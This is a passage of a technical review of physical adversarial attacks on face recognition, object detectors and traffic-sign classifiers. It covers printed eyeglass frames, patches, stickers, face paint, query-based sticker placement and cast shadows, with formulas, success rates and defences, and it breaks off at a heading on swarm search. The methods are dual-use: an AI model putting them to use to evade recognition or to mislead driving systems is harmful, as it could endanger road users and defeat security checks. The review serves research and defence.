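| Glasses | Pasted into new photographs | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| Glasses | Printed and worn | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead | Pasted into the training photographs | −0.053 | 0.221 |
| Forehead | Pasted into new photographs | 0.273 | 0.421 |
| Forehead | Printed and worn | 0.323 | 0.391 |

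For the glasses, the target's lead over the wearer shrank from 0.607 to 0.134 on new photographs and to 0.058 after printing. Most of the loss therefore occurred before printing, probably because Pautov and colleagues had optimised the patch on only 14 photographs. The printed results come from even fewer photographs, five for the glasses and three for the forehead.

The target came out ahead in both printed tests, but a system with a strict threshold would have rejected both matches. The similarities, 0.363 and 0.391, exceed the lowest threshold that Komkov and Petiushko cite, which corresponds to a false-match rate of 10%, but are far below the 0.823 threshold for a rate of 0.1%.

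In both studies, parts of the patches resembled facial features. Pautov and colleagues saw sketches of facial features in patches placed where those features belong. Komkov and Petiushko saw what looked like raised eyebrows on the hat stickers. They suggest that eyebrows appeared because people rely on them heavily to recognise faces, and that they looked raised because the sticker sat above the real ones. This explanation is a guess based on research on human vision, and they did not test whether ArcFace also relies on eyebrows.

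### Transfer to other detectors in 2026

Thys and colleagues reported in 2019 that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. Recent patches transfer better. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, using a program that kept adjusting the weight given to each detector. They then tested it on SSD, which they had not used in the optimisation. The table gives mAP in per cent on a large collection of everyday photographs, with a patch on each object. AdvPatch is an older method, which they optimised on YOLOv5 alone.

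| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.10 | 52.53 | 56.19 |
| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| AdvPatch | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| Zhu and colleagues' patch | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

On SSD, the new patch left mAP 20 points lower than a white square did. When Zhu and colleagues optimised a patch on both YOLOv5 and SSD, SSD's mAP fell to 21.00. The attack was therefore about 11 points weaker without access to SSD, but it remained largely effective. The older patch also transferred to Faster R-CNN, where it lowered mAP by 12 points more than the white square did.

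The white square reduced all three detectors' accuracy more than random noise did, so a test with noise as its only control may overstate the effect of optimisation. Zhu and colleagues give no scores for photographs without patches, so their results don't show how much accuracy the detectors lose when something merely covers part of an object.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report stronger transfer for patches that hide people. Their loss trains the patch to lower the detector's confidence, shift its boxes away from the person and disrupt the final step that discards duplicate boxes. They made a patch for each of eight detectors and tried every patch on all eight.

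Averaged over their results on pedestrian photographs, mAP was 10.4% when a patch met the detector used to make it and 16.4% when it met a different one. Clean photographs count as 100%, as in Thys and colleagues' test. Transfer could be very lopsided: between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, mAP was 1.15% in one direction and 44.25% in the other. (The paper's text and its table headings disagree about which is which, but the averages are the same either way.)

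### From file to camera

These transfer results come from digital tests, and the evidence from printed patches is much more limited. Zhu and colleagues show photographs of successful attacks but give no success rate. Yan and colleagues tested a 24 cm square printed patch 20 times at each of nine combinations of distance and angle, and report high success rates. However, every distance was 1.5 metres or less, which is closer than passers-by get to most surveillance cameras.

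*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an even smaller trial, with one printed patch and three bottles. The detector labelled the original bottle "chair" from the front and "television monitor" at a slight tilt. It still labelled the other two "bottle", once with 81% confidence, but drew their boxes in the wrong place.

The best figures on printed patches come from aerial photography. The physical results discussed in Woo and Lee (2026) come from an earlier experiment by Du, Chen and colleagues, who filmed cars from heights of 40 and 60 metres for *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). The table shows how far each patch lowered the detector's objectness score, with the camera results averaged over the cars and conditions tested.

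| Patch | Random pattern, in file | Optimised patch, in file | Optimised patch, on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 73% |
| Car roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 51% |
| Strips around car, side street | 22% | 81% | 41% |

The roof patch lost none of its effect in the side street, while the other two lost between two-fifths and half of theirs. Reductions in the car park varied widely around the average, from 25% for a white car in the sun to 79% for a blue car in the shade. Du and colleagues did not film cars with printed random patterns. This omission matters most in the car park, where the printed patch did no better than a random pattern had done in the digital test.

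A random pattern can make a detector much less accurate when it views the scene from above. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the detector's mAP was 56.22% on clean photographs, 20.01% with a random pattern on the roof and 5.98% with an optimised patch. The random pattern alone caused a drop of about 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised patch. Shrestha and colleagues likewise found that most of the raw success of their attacks on detectors came from having any object on the vehicle.

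Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed patches and detected no effect beyond that of their controls. But their test was too small to rule out the success rate of 0.121 that the simulation had predicted, since it could only exclude rates above 0.133.

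## Eyeglass frames and graffiti-like marks with computed colours

An attacker can hide computed colours inside the outline of something ordinary, such as a pair of glasses or graffiti. The attacker fixes the outline before computing the final colours.

### Printed eyeglass frames

For their 2016 attack, Sharif and colleagues used thick "geek" frames, which cover about 6.5% of a cropped photograph of a face. Their program starts with frames in one solid colour and adjusts the colours for up to 300 steps to minimise

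$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(x + r),\, t\big) + 0.15\,TV(r) + 0.25\,NPS(r)$$

Here *X* is a set of 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer, *r* is the colouring of the frames and *f* is the face-recognition model. The loss *ℓ* is low when the model identifies the face as the target *t*. Because the program adds up the loss over all the photographs, a single colouring has to work across small changes of pose. At each step, the program also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, since glasses move on the nose. The last two terms penalise speckle and unprintable colours. For dodging, the program instead maximises the loss for the wearer's true identity.

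Sharif and two co-authors, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, wore the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The room had no exterior windows, so the light hardly varied. Apart from a digital test on the commercial service Face++, the face-recognition attacks were white-box. The team had adapted a leading face-recognition network into two models, one that could recognise ten people and one that could recognise 143, including the three wearers in both cases. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold (0.85 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger one) chosen to keep false matches rare.

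| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87 | 48.48 |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22 | Sharif | 88.00 | 75.00 |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00 | Clive Owen | 16.13 | 0 |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100 | Colin Powell | 16.22 | 0 |
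| 143 people | Sharif | 100 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

Impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. With the threshold in place, neither of the two weakest impersonations worked even once.

When Sharif wore the standard frames to dodge the smaller model, it still identified him correctly in every photograph. The team then enlarged the frames to cover 10% of the image, which made them more conspicuous, and he dodged recognition in 80% of photographs. Of the ten people, only he wore glasses in the training photographs, so the team suspected that the model had learned to associate glasses with him.

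Both models recognised all three wearers without glasses, but the team did not report testing them in ordinary glasses. If a model can associate glasses with one person, an ordinary pair might also make it misidentify someone else.

### Frames from a generator

The 2016 formula does little to make a pattern look like a real design. The team later tried other rules, such as requiring symmetrical or repeated patterns, but had limited success, partly because real frames are not always symmetrical. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules with examples.

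They collected pictures of glasses from the web, kept 8,340 clean ones, and transferred the colours and textures onto a single frame shape. They used these images to train two networks against each other. A generator turned 25 random numbers into a frame design, and a discriminator learned to distinguish generated designs from real ones. The generator learned to produce designs that the discriminator classified as real.

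They then brought in the face-recognition model and kept its weights fixed. From this point the generator had to fool both the discriminator and the face model, and each of its updates combined two directions:

$$d = 0.25\, d_{\text{realism}} + 0.75\, d_{\text{attack}}$$

The program first scales the two directions so that neither outweighs the other. Training stops as soon as the face model is fooled, or after one pass through the pictures of frames, because longer training produced conspicuous designs. An attacker can then produce many different frames from one generator.

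This study included the control that was missing in 2016, at least digitally. The team took designs from the generator before any attack training and pasted them onto photographs of faces. They tested four face models, two built on a large network called VGG and two on a much smaller one called OpenFace. For each network, one model recognised 10 people and the other 143. The ordinary designs caused misidentification in 3% and 5% of cases on the VGG models and 14% and 22% on the OpenFace models, but almost never caused a face to be identified as a chosen person. The team had kept these rates low by adding faces with generated glasses to the training photographs, which also made the models harder to attack than those of 2016.

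The same three people wore the printed frames and were filmed moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Sharif and colleagues report that with the generator, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames and impersonation in 70%, compared with 67% and 31% with the 2016 method. Averaging the individual results gives a slightly lower figure for impersonation with the generator, 68%. The table shows the results for each wearer, averaged over the four models, in per cent.

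| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, generator | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Bauer | 96 | 99 | 50 | 70 |
| Bhagavatula | 95 | 99 | 43 | 64 |

Nearly all of the generator's advantage in dodging comes from Sharif, the wearer who had needed larger frames in 2016. For the other two wearers, the older method's success rate was already near the maximum. The advantage in impersonation is spread more evenly across the three wearers, but the test favoured the generator in several ways.

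In eight of the twelve impersonations, the team gave up on at least one randomly chosen target before the one they reported, mainly because the eyeglass frames contained extreme colours that would not print. One attempt needed four targets. Some of the reported results are still weak. Bhagavatula passed as the actor Daniel Radcliffe in only 3% of video frames, and in four of the twelve cases no video frame reached the confidence threshold. The team also drew 48 designs from each generator and printed only the one that did best in digital tests.

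The two methods also handled head pose differently. For the generator, the team photographed each wearer in 3D-printed glasses with green marker dots, which let the program fit every design to the exact angle of the head. The 2016 method only shifted and turned the frames slightly. The realistic designs alone therefore cannot explain the higher success rates. In digital tests, where neither printing nor fitting matters, the two methods performed about equally. Both succeeded at dodging every time and at impersonation 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

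To prepare for changes of light, the team measured how the printed colours changed with brightness and built this into the training. As they varied a lamp from the brightness of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. Without this step, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, although with only four models the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success on the VGG models, while the OpenFace models were easier to fool when the wearer looked up or down.

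A wearer may not need custom-made frames to dodge recognition. The team trained generators on 100 of the 143 people and picked ten designs. In a digital test on the larger VGG model, at least one of the ten worked for 92% of the remaining people. The attacks worked less well when transferred to a different network. Of the video frames that had fooled a VGG model, 44% to 52% also fooled the matching OpenFace model, while 20% to 28% of those that had fooled an OpenFace model also fooled the matching VGG model. These rates are well above what ordinary designs achieved in the digital control, so some of the attack carried over.

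### Stickers in the shape of vandalism

Many road signs already carry stickers or paint, which offers a different disguise. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe RP2, the sticker attack on stop signs. They wanted the marks to "hide in the human psyche", meaning that people would see them and think nothing of them. Wang and colleagues later estimated the attack's success rate per approach at only 6.6%.

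RP2 computes the marks in two rounds. In the first, the program may alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favours strong changes in a few places, which shows where the classifier is most easily misled. The attacker then places a mask of graffiti-like shapes over those areas, and the program optimises the colours within the shapes. The program averages over real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, as well as simulated changes, because simulation alone may miss physical effects.

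Eykholt and colleagues built one classifier for American signs and another for German signs plus American stop signs. They tried two kinds of marks on a real stop sign, lettering that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" and a set of black-and-white blocks. They also covered a sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign. Each attack aimed to make the classifier read the stop sign as a chosen speed limit sign. In the laboratory, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. On the road, they drove towards it at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth video frame. The table gives success rates in per cent.

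| Marks | Classifier | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded poster | American | 100 | 100 |
| Graffiti lettering | American | 66.67 | Not reported |
| Black-and-white blocks | American | 100 | 84.8 |
| Black-and-white blocks | German | 80 | 87.5 |

The lettering failed from five positions, all within about three metres of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that the letters did not line up well with the vulnerable regions. They tested only one design of each kind, which is too few to establish whether readable marks are generally weaker than abstract ones.

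The researchers compared the sign with stickers to a clean sign, but not to one with plain blocks in the same places. Still, merely covering part of the sign would be unlikely to make the classifier label it as the chosen speed limit so often.

The more serious objection is that both models they attacked were classifiers, and a person had cropped every image to the sign beforehand. A car has to find the sign first. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from an early version of the study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

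They argue that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, because every sign fills the picture in the same way. A detector draws its own boxes, which are never quite accurate, so the pattern's position within the box changes each time. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and a small picture may need fewer changes to mislead a model.

Eykholt and colleagues later tested part of this argument by randomly cropping the images of the black-and-white blocks, while keeping most of the sign in view. This weakened the attack but did not stop it. The American classifier gave the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and misread the sign in some way in 90%. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. The original stickers did not fool detectors, but they had not been designed to. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of RP2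 did fool YOLO, and in 2019 Thys and colleagues confirmed that detectors can be fooled, using patches that hide people.

### Altered logos and invented signs

An attacker can fool a sign-recognition system without touching a road sign. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered shop-style logos and invented signs so that a recognition system classifies them as traffic signs. Their system looks for circles in each video frame, crops them and passes them to a classifier with 43 classes of German traffic sign. The classifier has to choose one of the 43 even when the circle is a logo. Normally its confidence is low and its answer changes from frame to frame, so the system can discard the result, but the attack makes the answer confident and steady.

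The two disguises restrict the computed colours differently. For a logo, the program may alter any part of the picture, but large changes are penalised so that the logo remains recognisable. An invented sign starts as a plain coloured disc, and the program may use any colours inside a shape such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!". Like the eyeglass frames, the invented signs have a familiar outline around an arbitrary pattern.

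For the road test, the team printed two signs of each kind on posters 76 cm square, mounted them on a pole and drove towards them at about 16 km/h. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the longer account of the attacks, gives slightly different results. It also reports results from running the videos through a second classifier, which the team had not used to design the signs. The table shows success rates in per cent.

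| Printed sign | *Rogue Signs* | *DARTS* | *DARTS*, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logo | 56.60 | 52.50 | 32.73 |
| Invented sign | 95.24 | 96.51 | 97.71 |
| Altered traffic sign | 95.74 | 92.82 | 96.68 |

*Rogue Signs* opens by reporting a success rate of over 95% on the road, which is true of the invented signs but not of the logos. All of these rates also exclude frames in which the system found no sign, so a poster that the system misses does not count as a failure.

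In the digital tests, 85.71% of 140 altered logos fooled the classifier, a higher rate than for the invented signs. This suggests that a recognisable logo leaves enough room for the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues think that one of the two printed logos had a difficult target, but two posters of each kind are too few to tell whether they are right.

The results on the second classifier depend heavily on which signs are tested. In the digital test, only 3.33% of the invented signs transferred to it. On the road, the figure was 97.71%, but only for the single best sign, which the team had selected for its strong performance in simulation. The high figure is a fair warning because an attacker needs only one sign that works, but it does not measure how invented signs usually perform.

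Training the classifier on attacked images cut the attack's digital success rate from 85.71% to 11.42% for logos and from 54.34% to 2.53% for altered traffic signs. The training examples were attacked traffic signs, which may be why the defence worked less well on logos.

### Stripes painted on a face

Glasses and stickers require careful printing, and the 2016 frames also had to be computed for each wearer. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for one pattern that anyone could paint on their face to evade face recognition. They used only stripes and chevrons, and their program adjusted only the width, angle and colours. A person would recognise the result as face paint, although it would stand out in most places.

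The program laid each pattern over photographs of faces and used gradient descent to reduce the painted face's similarity to the same person's other pictures, as measured by four face-recognition models. The team tested the best patterns on ten models. They used GPT-5.2 to add the paint to 92 photographs for a more realistic preview, then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with five head positions and two distances. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in per cent, at recognising that photographs showed the same person.

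| Pattern | Painted by GPT-5.2 | Painted on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Random | 88.0 | 94.9 |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 69.3 | 82.8 |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 26.2 | 80.2 |

The random pattern covers the face in a similar way, and it lowered the models' performance on real faces by less than five percentage points. The chevrons lowered it by 19, so most of their effect comes from the optimisation. But the simulation greatly exaggerated that effect. In simulation the chevrons were also far more effective than the stripes, while on real skin the two were almost equal.

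Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the chevrons, accuracy fell to 49% and 55% on two versions of FaceNet, an older design, but stayed above 90% on all three transformers, a newer type of network. Someone wearing the paint would have to know which kind of model the recognition system used.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that their good lighting and sharp photographs made recognition easier than it would be in a street. They found that the paint moved most comparisons closer to the threshold for a match, often without crossing it, so more would fail under a stricter threshold. This may explain why several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. The team did not test Face ID systematically, and making a phone reject its owner is much easier than evading a camera that is searching for a face in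 a crowd.

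## Cartoon stickers placed by search

Wei, Guo and Yu's attacker uses an ordinary cartoon sticker unchanged, whereas glasses, graffiti and face paint all need colours that a program has chosen. A program decides only where on the face to put the sticker and at what angle. In this black-box attack, the program pastes the sticker into a photograph of the face, submits the result to a face-recognition model, and reads the names and confidence scores it returns. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in their follow-up, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, that some commercial services also return scores.

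### How the search works

The program first locates the facial features and rules out positions that would cover them, which leaves mostly the cheeks and forehead. Many systems check for a live person, for example by skin texture or blinking, and a sticker over an eye could cause the wearer to fail that check.

The program then draws a population of random placements, each with a position and an angle. It queries the model with each one and ranks them by the model's confidence in the true identity, lowest first. It generates new candidates by crossover, which combines existing placements and can produce one far from any of them, and by trying positions right next to the best placements so far. It keeps the better candidates and repeats the cycle.

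Once the model's confidence in a wrong identity comes close to its confidence in the true one, the program now looks for placements that make the wrong identity score higher. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.40 in the true identity and 0.35 in a wrong one. A placement that changes these scores to 0.41 and 0.43 makes the model give the wrong name, even though it raises the true identity's score. A program that only tried to lower the true identity's score would prefer a placement that gives 0.37 and 0.30, which leaves the true identity ahead.

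### Why nearby positions are worth trying

Searching near a good placement helps only if successful positions lie close together. Wei, Guo and Yu tested every permitted position. Among the faces where at least one position worked, the successful positions clustered on 96.5% of faces in one collection and 97.8% in the other.

The 2022 study gives some idea of which areas are vulnerable, although its patches had computed colours as well as chosen positions. Against three face-recognition models, the program put 43% to 58% of the patches between the eyebrows and most of the rest on the forehead. Wei and colleagues suggest that patches there have more influence because they are close to the eyes and eyebrows.

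Clustering reduces the number of queries the search needs. On FaceNet, the clustered search achieved dodging on 76.26% of faces with an average of about 478 queries. An exhaustive search took about 11,640 queries, roughly 24 times as many, and raised the success rate only to 79.52%. For the remaining fifth or so of faces, no tested placement of that sticker worked.

These figures don't show how often a sticker would work in a random position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* shows how much position can matter for patches with computed colours. To build its dataset, *PatchMap*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved these patches in steps of two pixels across 50,000 ordinary photographs, each 224 pixels square, and recorded the answers of a standard classifier, ResNet-50. The table compares the percentage of photographs on which a patch fooled the classifier from a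 random position with the percentage on which it did so from at least one position.

| Patch | Size in pixels | Random position | At least one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate" | 50 × 50 | 39 | 84 |
| "Plate" | 25 × 25 | 19 | 79 |
| "Electric guitar" | 50 × 50 | 32 | 94 |
| "Electric guitar" | 25 × 25 | 19 | 82 |

Shrinking the "plate" patch halved its success rate at a random position but lowered it by only five percentage points when the attacker could choose the best position. Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the photograph, succeeded in at least one position on roughly 70% of images. Kimhi and colleagues also tried placing the larger "plate" patch over the most recognisable part of the main object, without any queries. That raised its success rate only from 39% to 46%, so most of the benefit of an exhaustive search comes from details of the individual image.

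### Results on other models

Two follow-ups ran the original search again and got much lower success rates on FaceNet. In the 2022 study, dodging succeeded on 48.82% of faces for FaceNet, 35.39% for ArcFace and 42.93% for CosFace, another public model. Impersonation succeeded on 41.63%, 29.40% and 35.64%, respectively. The second follow-up, *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), measured 42.2% on FaceNet. A different sticker, a smaller one or another version of FaceNet could explain the drop from the original 76%, which is therefore not a general success rate for stickers on FaceNet.

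The 2023 study also reports a face-identification test in which the original search has the same three dodging rates as in 2022, to the decimal place, so it probably reuses those results. But it gives an average of 1,666 queries for FaceNet, while the 2022 study gives 408. The 2022 average counts only successful attacks. The 2023 average fits a calculation that adds about 1,200 queries for each failed face and divides the total by the number of successes. The same calculation roughly reproduces the figures for the other two models. An attacker who can't tell in advance which faces will work also has to use queries on the ones that fail.

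Wei and colleagues designed a new search in 2023 because they had noticed that the clusters lie in similar places on different models. The attacker can therefore learn where they are on a model whose weights are known, and use the queries to adjust the result to the real target. In place of one best placement, the program learns a probability distribution over placements:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \lambda \log p(\theta)\right]$$

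Here *θ* is a sticker's placement (its horizontal position, vertical position and angle), and *p* is the distribution over placements. The loss *L* is high when a sticker at *θ* misleads the known model. The second term favours a spread-out distribution, since log *p* is large wherever the distribution is concentrated. Without it, the program could settle on a single placement, which might not work on another model. The distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, so it can cover several clusters of placements on one face.

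The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 faces for which each method made the model give a wrong name. The faces come from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The program learned its distribution on FaceNet, so only the other four rows are black-box results for the new method. In the middle column, the attacker used the centre of the learned distribution without further adjustment.

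| Model | Original search | Placement learned on FaceNet | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 42.2 | 72.6 | 83.0 |
| SphereFace | 31.3 | 23.1 | 61.9 |
| MobileFaceNet | 65.9 | 52.4 | 96.2 |
| ArcFace | 43.7 | 12.7 | 53.2 |
| CosFace | 61.6 | 17.5 | 65.5 |

On MobileFaceNet, the new search's success rate was 30 percentage points higher than the original's, so the original must have missed many placements that worked. In the earlier test on FaceNet, by contrast, the original search fell only about three points short of an exhaustive search. The ceiling of 79.52% applies to one sticker on one model, and it can be much higher for other stickers or models.

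Moving a sticker also fools models that classify ordinary photographs. With the new search, VGG16's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 22.5%, while the accuracy of ViT-Base, a transformer, fell only from 78.2% to 61.4%. Transformers were also the most robust to painted faces.

### How much the picture matters

The original experiment had no control for the possibility that a sticker might work just by covering skin in a well-chosen place. The 2023 study comes close to providing one. Wei and colleagues ran the new search with cartoon stickers, with random noise, and with a patch from LaVAN, an older method that computes noise patterns. They label the rows of results with pictures of the patterns, so the table below assumes that the rows follow the order in the caption. Success rates are in per cent.

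| Pattern | FaceNet | SphereFace | MobileFaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cartoon sticker | 83.0 | 61.9 | 96.2 | 53.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
| Second cartoon sticker | 79.9 | 62.2 | 97.1 | 52.7 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| LaVAN patch | 79.3 | 49.1 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 96.7 | 71.3 |
| Random noise | 72.2 | 37.9 | 86.1 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 51.6 |

If that reading is right, the sceptic is largely correct. Random noise in a well-chosen place worked on about half of the faces, and replacing it with a cartoon raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The picture mattered most on CosFace, where the first cartoon did more than twice as well as noise, and least on MobileFaceNet and FaceNet. A plain white patch might have come closer to the cartoons than noise did, since a white square beat random noise in Zhu and colleagues' tests on detectors. Differences in shape or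 area between the patterns could also explain part of the gap.

Wei and colleagues conclude that cartoons outperform both kinds of meaningless pattern. Their results support this for random noise, but the LaVAN patch seems to have matched the cartoons on average and clearly beaten them on ArcFace and CosFace.

### From the photograph to the cheek

A sticker curves when it is stuck to a face, so a program that pastes in a flat picture searches for the best place for the wrong shape. Wei, Guo and Yu therefore used a 3D model to bend the sticker's image to the surface of the face before each query. The bending made a large difference on real faces. Their best physical result was success in 98.46% of video frames, whereas stickers placed without the bending model fooled FaceNet in only about 48% to 60%.

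Clustering should help here too. People can't place a sticker on a forehead exactly where a program specifies, but a small error does little harm if the neighbouring positions also work. The 2022 study measured this digitally for 25-by-30-pixel patches with computed colours. Shifting them by two pixels left the success rate on FaceNet at 96.65%, and shifting them by five lowered it to 79.24%.

Physical success rates depend heavily on how researchers choose their subjects. In the 2022 study, Wei and colleagues filmed only people for whom they had already found an attack that worked digitally. This is a sensible way to test whether an attack survives the camera, but it leaves out everyone for whom the search found nothing. A sticker that succeeds in 98.46% of frames when placed at a known good position may therefore still not work for a fifth of people.

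The 2023 physical test used a cartoon sticker on a volunteer's face and varied the conditions one at a time. The sticker succeeded in 85.42% of attempts with the face straight on, 79.31% with the head turned by 15 degrees and 56.52% at 30 degrees. The success rate was 60.38% with the head tilted up or down by 15 degrees, 60.42% with changes of distance and 62.82% with changes of lighting. Wei and colleagues describe the attack as impersonation, but they count any wrong name as a success, so these are dodging rates.

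### Stickers on road signs

The original search also works on road signs. Wei, Guo and Yu report a success rate of 83.5% in their table and 85% in their text. But the attacker has to search again for every sign because each sticker gets its own position.

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for one position where plain black or white rectangles would work on several signs. Their target was LISA-CNN, a small classifier for American road signs. They took Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and found the area the three shapes share. They tried stickers of many sizes throughout that area and kept the placement that gave the highest average confidence in wrong answers. The table gives LISA-CNN's confidence in the wrong answer, in per cent, for the best placement of each kind.

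| Stickers | Stop | Yield | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black | 86.85 | 65.44 | 88.42 |
| One white | 37.79 | Not fooled | 90.49 |
| Two black | 60.67 | 55.24 | 75.27 |
| Black first, white second | 49.17 | 23.70 | 95.41 |
| White first, black second | 67.25 | 58.87 | 87.05 |
| Two white | 25.98 | Not fooled | 91.50 |

A single black sticker worked best overall. It measured 40% of the sign's size in one direction and 50% in the other, or about a fifth of the area of a box drawn around the sign. Larger black stickers generally produced more confident errors, which Etim and Szefer attribute to the stickers hiding more of the sign.

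For white stickers, by contrast, the average confidence stayed at about 32% over a wide range of sizes. A correctly classified sign counts as zero in the average, so one sign misread with 95% confidence would by itself produce an average of roughly 32%. Most white stickers probably fooled the classifier only on the merge sign.

In 15 of the 16 successful cases, the classifier's wrong answer was "pedestrian crossing". The same wrong answer can therefore recur without any computed pattern, which weakens one argument that noise patches contain features of a category. Brown and colleagues have a stronger case because they chose "toaster" in advance, whereas Etim and Szefer accepted any wrong answer.

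The term "universal" somewhat overstates a result from three images and one classifier. Etim and Szefer ran no physical tests, for reasons of safety and practicality, and a classifier doesn't have to find the sign in the scene before reading it. Still, if a plain black rectangle in a well-chosen place can fool a classifier, a study of computed stickers on signs should include one as a control.

### Training models to resist stickers

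One defence is to add photographs of faces with stickers to a model's training data, along with the correct names. Wei, Guo and Yu tried this and then attacked the retrained model. Retraining cut the attack's success rate by roughly 16 to 19 percentage points for the sticker used in the training photographs, but by only 2 to 3 points for a different one, so the model had apparently learned to handle one particular sticker.

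The 2023 study got much better protection by varying the stickers' position during training. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of the original search and the new one on faces from the same collection as before. "Random positions" means the stickers could be anywhere in the training photographs. In the third row, a generator network chose both the pattern and the position of the training patches. In the last row, the program kept relearning the worst positions as the model improved.

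| Training | FaceNet, original search | FaceNet, new search | ArcFace, original search | ArcFace, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.2 | 83.0 | 43.7 | 53.2 |
| Stickers in random positions | 21.2 | 31.4 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| Patches from a generator | 11.4 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Stickers in the worst positions | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.4 |

(The paper's text gives 5.6% for the first figure in the last row.) Random positions alone at least halved the original search's success on FaceNet, and this improvement takes little computation because it requires no search during training. None of the three methods made the models worse at recognising faces without stickers.

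On ArcFace, the original search was weaker than the new one before retraining but stronger against every retrained model. Testing the defence only with the attack that was strongest before retraining would therefore overestimate the protection. All of these attacks also move a fixed pattern around, so the low numbers don't show that the models would resist an unfamiliar sticker.

Retraining helped much less in the 2022 study. Wei and colleagues chose the colours and position of a patch together, retrained three models on the resulting examples, and attacked them again. The attack's success rate fell only from 96.65% to 93.96% on FaceNet, and rose slightly on ArcFace, from 72.09% to 72.71%. They attribute this to the patches being able to go anywhere on the face except over the key features, which makes it hard for the training examples to cover the full range of positions.

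## Shadows, wear and edge marks on traffic signs

An attacker can also change how a sign looks by casting a shadow on it, without printing anything or touching the sign. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used a piece of cardboard to cast a triangular shadow on a speed limit sign, and a classifier misread the sign in every frame of a video. As with the cartoon stickers, a program searches for the best position using only the model's confidence scores, but here it also searches for the best shape.

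### Simulating a shadow

The program first looks for a good shadow in an image file. It converts the image to LAB, a format that stores each pixel's lightness (L) separately from its colour (A and B). For every pixel that lies on the sign and inside the triangle, it multiplies the lightness by a number *k*:

$$(L, A, B) \rightarrow (kL, A, B)$$

Zhong and colleagues simulate a shadow by multiplying the lightness of each shaded pixel by 0.43, the average ratio of lightness inside the shadow to lightness outside it in 400 photographs of real shadows. On a scale from 0 to 100, a pixel with a lightness of 70 becomes 70 × 0.43 ≈ 30. The simulation does not change colour, because the ratios for the two colour channels were close to 1, at 0.99 and 0.90.

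The shadow reduces contrast within the triangle. A symbol with a lightness of 20 on a background of 70 differs from it by 50 in sunlight but by only about 21 in the shade. The shadow's border also adds an edge that the sign doesn't have, since neighbouring background pixels on either side of it differ by 40. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mapped which parts of one shadowed sign influenced a classifier. The classifier still relied mostly on the relevant parts of the sign, but the shadow's border added misleading cues.

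### Searching with a swarm

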